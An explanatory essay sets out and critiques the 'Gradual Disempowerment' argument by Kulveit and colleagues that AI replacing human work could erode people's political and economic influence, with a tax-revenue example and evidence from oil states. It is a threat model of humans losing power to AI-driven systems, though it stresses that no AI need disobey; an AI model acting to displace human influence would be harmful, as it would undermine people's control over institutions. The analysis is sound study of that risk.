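Governments have also had a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because they need people's work and taxes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove that reason without any sudden takeover. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
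2. People influence them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because they depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one system spread to others, for example when companies use new wealth to influence laws.
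6. People could therefore lose the power to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US national output for over a century. Suppose a government takes a quarter of wages in tax, and $1 billion spent on schools raises future wages by $5 billion. The government gets back $1.25 billion, so it would pay for the schools even if it cared only about revenue. If AI did most jobs and the same spending raised wages by only $1 billion, the government would get back $250 million. It would then pay for the schools only if it cared about the children or feared losing votes.

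The argument doesn't require any AI system to disobey. Every company could have AI that does what its designers intend, and still replace its staff because its competitors were doing so. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems in this way is not enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome.

Critics can object to the third claim, because people don't need a job to have influence. Pensioners vote, own shares and receive generous benefits in many democracies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through investments or public payments, but argue that people could still lose influence as AI systems made more of the decisions. Pensioners are also a limited test of the claim, because their countries still depend on other people's work.

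Countries that depend on oil revenue come closer to the case Kulveit and colleagues describe, and the evidence from them is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and found in 2011 that oil wealth did not generally cause authoritarian rule. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, though even oil states need human soldiers and officials.

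It is also uncertain whether AI will replace nearly all human work. People may keep paying for human teachers, nurses and performers, and the law could bar AI systems from owning property. Gradual change also leaves time to respond. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of American voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, so voters can still put pressure on politicians over AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which is Stigler's argument on a larger scale.

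If they are right, the timing of any protection matters. If a government promised everyone a basic income after it had stopped needing their work, it would lose little by breaking the promise. People have more power to demand shares in AI companies, or rights that courts can enforce, while employers and governments still depend on them.
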